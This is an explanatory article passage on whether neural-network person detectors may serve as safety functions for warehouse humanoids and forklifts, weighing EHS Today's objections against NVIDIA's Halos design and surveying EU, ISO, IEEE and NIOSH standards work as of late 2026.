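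Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a more ambitious proposal from Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that prepares training data for AI. Cass wants robots to learn continuously from every unexpected situation and failure. He puts humanoids about a decade behind self-driving cars in the systems this needs, which his company would profit from building. Continuous learning also conflicts with testing, because each lesson changes the model and makes earlier test results less relevant. A workable compromise is to collect failures continuously but release updates rarely, with a full set of tests before each one.

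### Whether a learned detector may be a safety function

A robot can use a neural network to find people and still rely on an ordinary scanner to trigger a stop. It is harder to decide whether the network itself may be the safety function, in which case nothing would stop the robot if the network failed to recognise a person.

An article in EHS Today, a magazine for workplace safety managers, argues that the robot may not yield, because nobody can know how a learned system will behave in every rare situation. After an accident, nobody may be able to explain the system's decision either. The article recommends a separate layer that checks distances, speeds and sensor readings by defined rules and stops the robot even when the navigation software has misread the scene.

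The article's comparison of a detector's errors to a chatbot's invented answers is weak, because a person detector doesn't compose anything and testers can count its misses. One of the article's examples also counts against its case. In 2018, a robot at a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent while working as designed, and 24 people went to hospital. Nobody had considered what the robot was carrying, so a safety system without any AI can evidently have a gap that no broken part explains.

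The stronger objection is that redundancy may not protect a worker when both channels are neural networks. Two conventional channels protect her because the same part seldom breaks in both at once, but two copies of one network will both miss her if she crouches in a way the training data didn't include. Even two different networks may share this weakness if they learned from similar images.

Agility and the chip company NVIDIA argue the opposite, partly because of the limits of conventional sensors. Forklifts that load trailers often move very slowly or stop because their onboard sensors wrongly detect the walls and cargo as obstacles. A sensor that could distinguish a wall from a person would let the forklifts work at full speed, and people would have less reason to bypass it.

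NVIDIA's answer is Halos for Robotics, a package of hardware and software that it extended from its work on self-driving cars. Its computer, IGX Thor, has a "safety island" with its own power, clock and connections, physically separate from the processors that run the AI. In one design for warehouses, fixed cameras watch the floor and the software works in four steps:

1. A neural network detects and tracks people and vehicles in the camera images.
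2. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
3. Another component combines reports from several cameras and discards any that are out of date.
4. A simple program on the safety island decides whether to stop the robot, change its speed or leave it alone.

The last step is the kind of checkable logic that EHS Today's article calls for. The disagreement between the two sides is about its inputs, because even a faultless program will make the wrong decision if the cameras miss a person on the floor.

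How much this matters depends on what the detector is allowed to do. In NVIDIA's trailer example, the system switches off the forklift's own safety sensors when the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. It switches them back on when a worker enters. Suppose workers enter twice an hour while the sensors are off, and the cameras miss one entry in 10,000. There would be two dangerous misses every 10,000 hours, which is 200 times the limit for level d. If the cameras could only add stops, the forklift's own sensors would still protect a worker the cameras missed.

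The monitor is meant to handle these cases by restoring the onboard sensors when the images become unreliable. It should work well for a failed lamp or steam on a lens. A strange posture in good light is harder to detect, and the comparable monitor that Thumm and colleagues tested caught hardly any tracking failures. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the trailer design as a safety concept, which is a much earlier stage than certifying a working installation.

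NVIDIA also describes the safety island as capable of SIL 3, the industrial grade above the one that corresponds to level d. That grade covers how reliably the hardware can run a safety function, not how reliably a network on the same computer finds people.

The companies making this case would profit if it were accepted. NVIDIA sells the platform, and its staff lead the group writing the international specification for AI in safety functions. NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects products built on its platform, although a separate certification body makes the final decision. Agility is using both the platform and the laboratory for Digit 5. According to Claims Journal, Agility had revenue of about $1.8 million in 2025 against an operating loss of $140 million, and in September 2026 it was preparing for a stock market listing that valued it at $2.5 billion. It had about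 $300 million in orders. Its chief business officer said that customers cannot put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. The interests behind the EHS Today article are less clear, but makers of conventional scanners and safety controllers would benefit if buyers accepted its argument.

Neither side is necessarily wrong. A miss rate for each company's person detector would do more to settle the argument than any description of the hardware, but neither Agility nor NVIDIA gives one in these announcements. Until independent testers can check that figure, it is much easier to justify using a learned detector as an additional trigger for slowing the robot than using it to let the robot speed up.

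The standards bodies have not ruled out the more ambitious option of using AI inside a safety function. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), already describes methods for doing this, as well as for guarding an AI-controlled machine with conventional safety functions. The report sets no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, is meant to. The first part of TS 22440 covers both arrangements, according to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*. The third part, which will contain worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

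### The rules in December 2026

In the European Union, a manufacturer whose robot arm follows the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 can now presume that it meets the Machinery Directive safety requirements that the standard covers. This presumption applies because the Commission published the standard's references in the EU's Official Journal, which IBF Solutions reports happened on 7 September 2026. The Commission's decision lists the 2011 editions of both parts among the standards that the European standards bodies have revised.

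The presumption may need renewing soon. According to Agility, the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Directive in early 2027. In a draft request to the standards bodies, the European Commission ties the presumption under the Regulation to standards listed in the Official Journal. The September listing was made under the Directive, so a firm that plans to sell a robot arm in 2027 should check whether the standard is also listed under the Regulation.

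The Regulation, as adopted in 2023, also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A detector that keeps learning while in use seems clearly covered. It is less obvious how the phrase applies to a network whose weights stay fixed after training, so a manufacturer would do well to settle that with an assessor before designing a robot around such a network.

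Humanoids have no finished safety standard of their own. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE, explains that most existing standards assume a robot that stays upright without effort. The average humanoid in its survey is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg, enough to make a fall dangerous. The report calls stability the main bottleneck and proposes that ASTM develop the test methods, IEEE the performance measures and ISO the safety limits.

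ISO's part of that work is ISO 25785-1. The draft covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It excludes homes, public places and fully remote-controlled robots. Agility and NVIDIA both contribute to the draft, which had reached committee consultation by June 2026, with several stages left before publication. A second part will cover how to install such robots for a particular job, which is where most questions about yielding to workers arise.

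The United States is at an earlier stage. On 23 November 2026 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace safety but does not regulate it, asked the public for information about humanoids at work. Its eight questions include which tests or measures would show how safe these robots are in realistic working conditions, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026). NIOSH also notes that experience with fixed industrial robots may not fully answer the questions raised by machines that walk, work autonomously and run software that changes. Comments are due by 22 February 2027, and the notice proposes no new rules.
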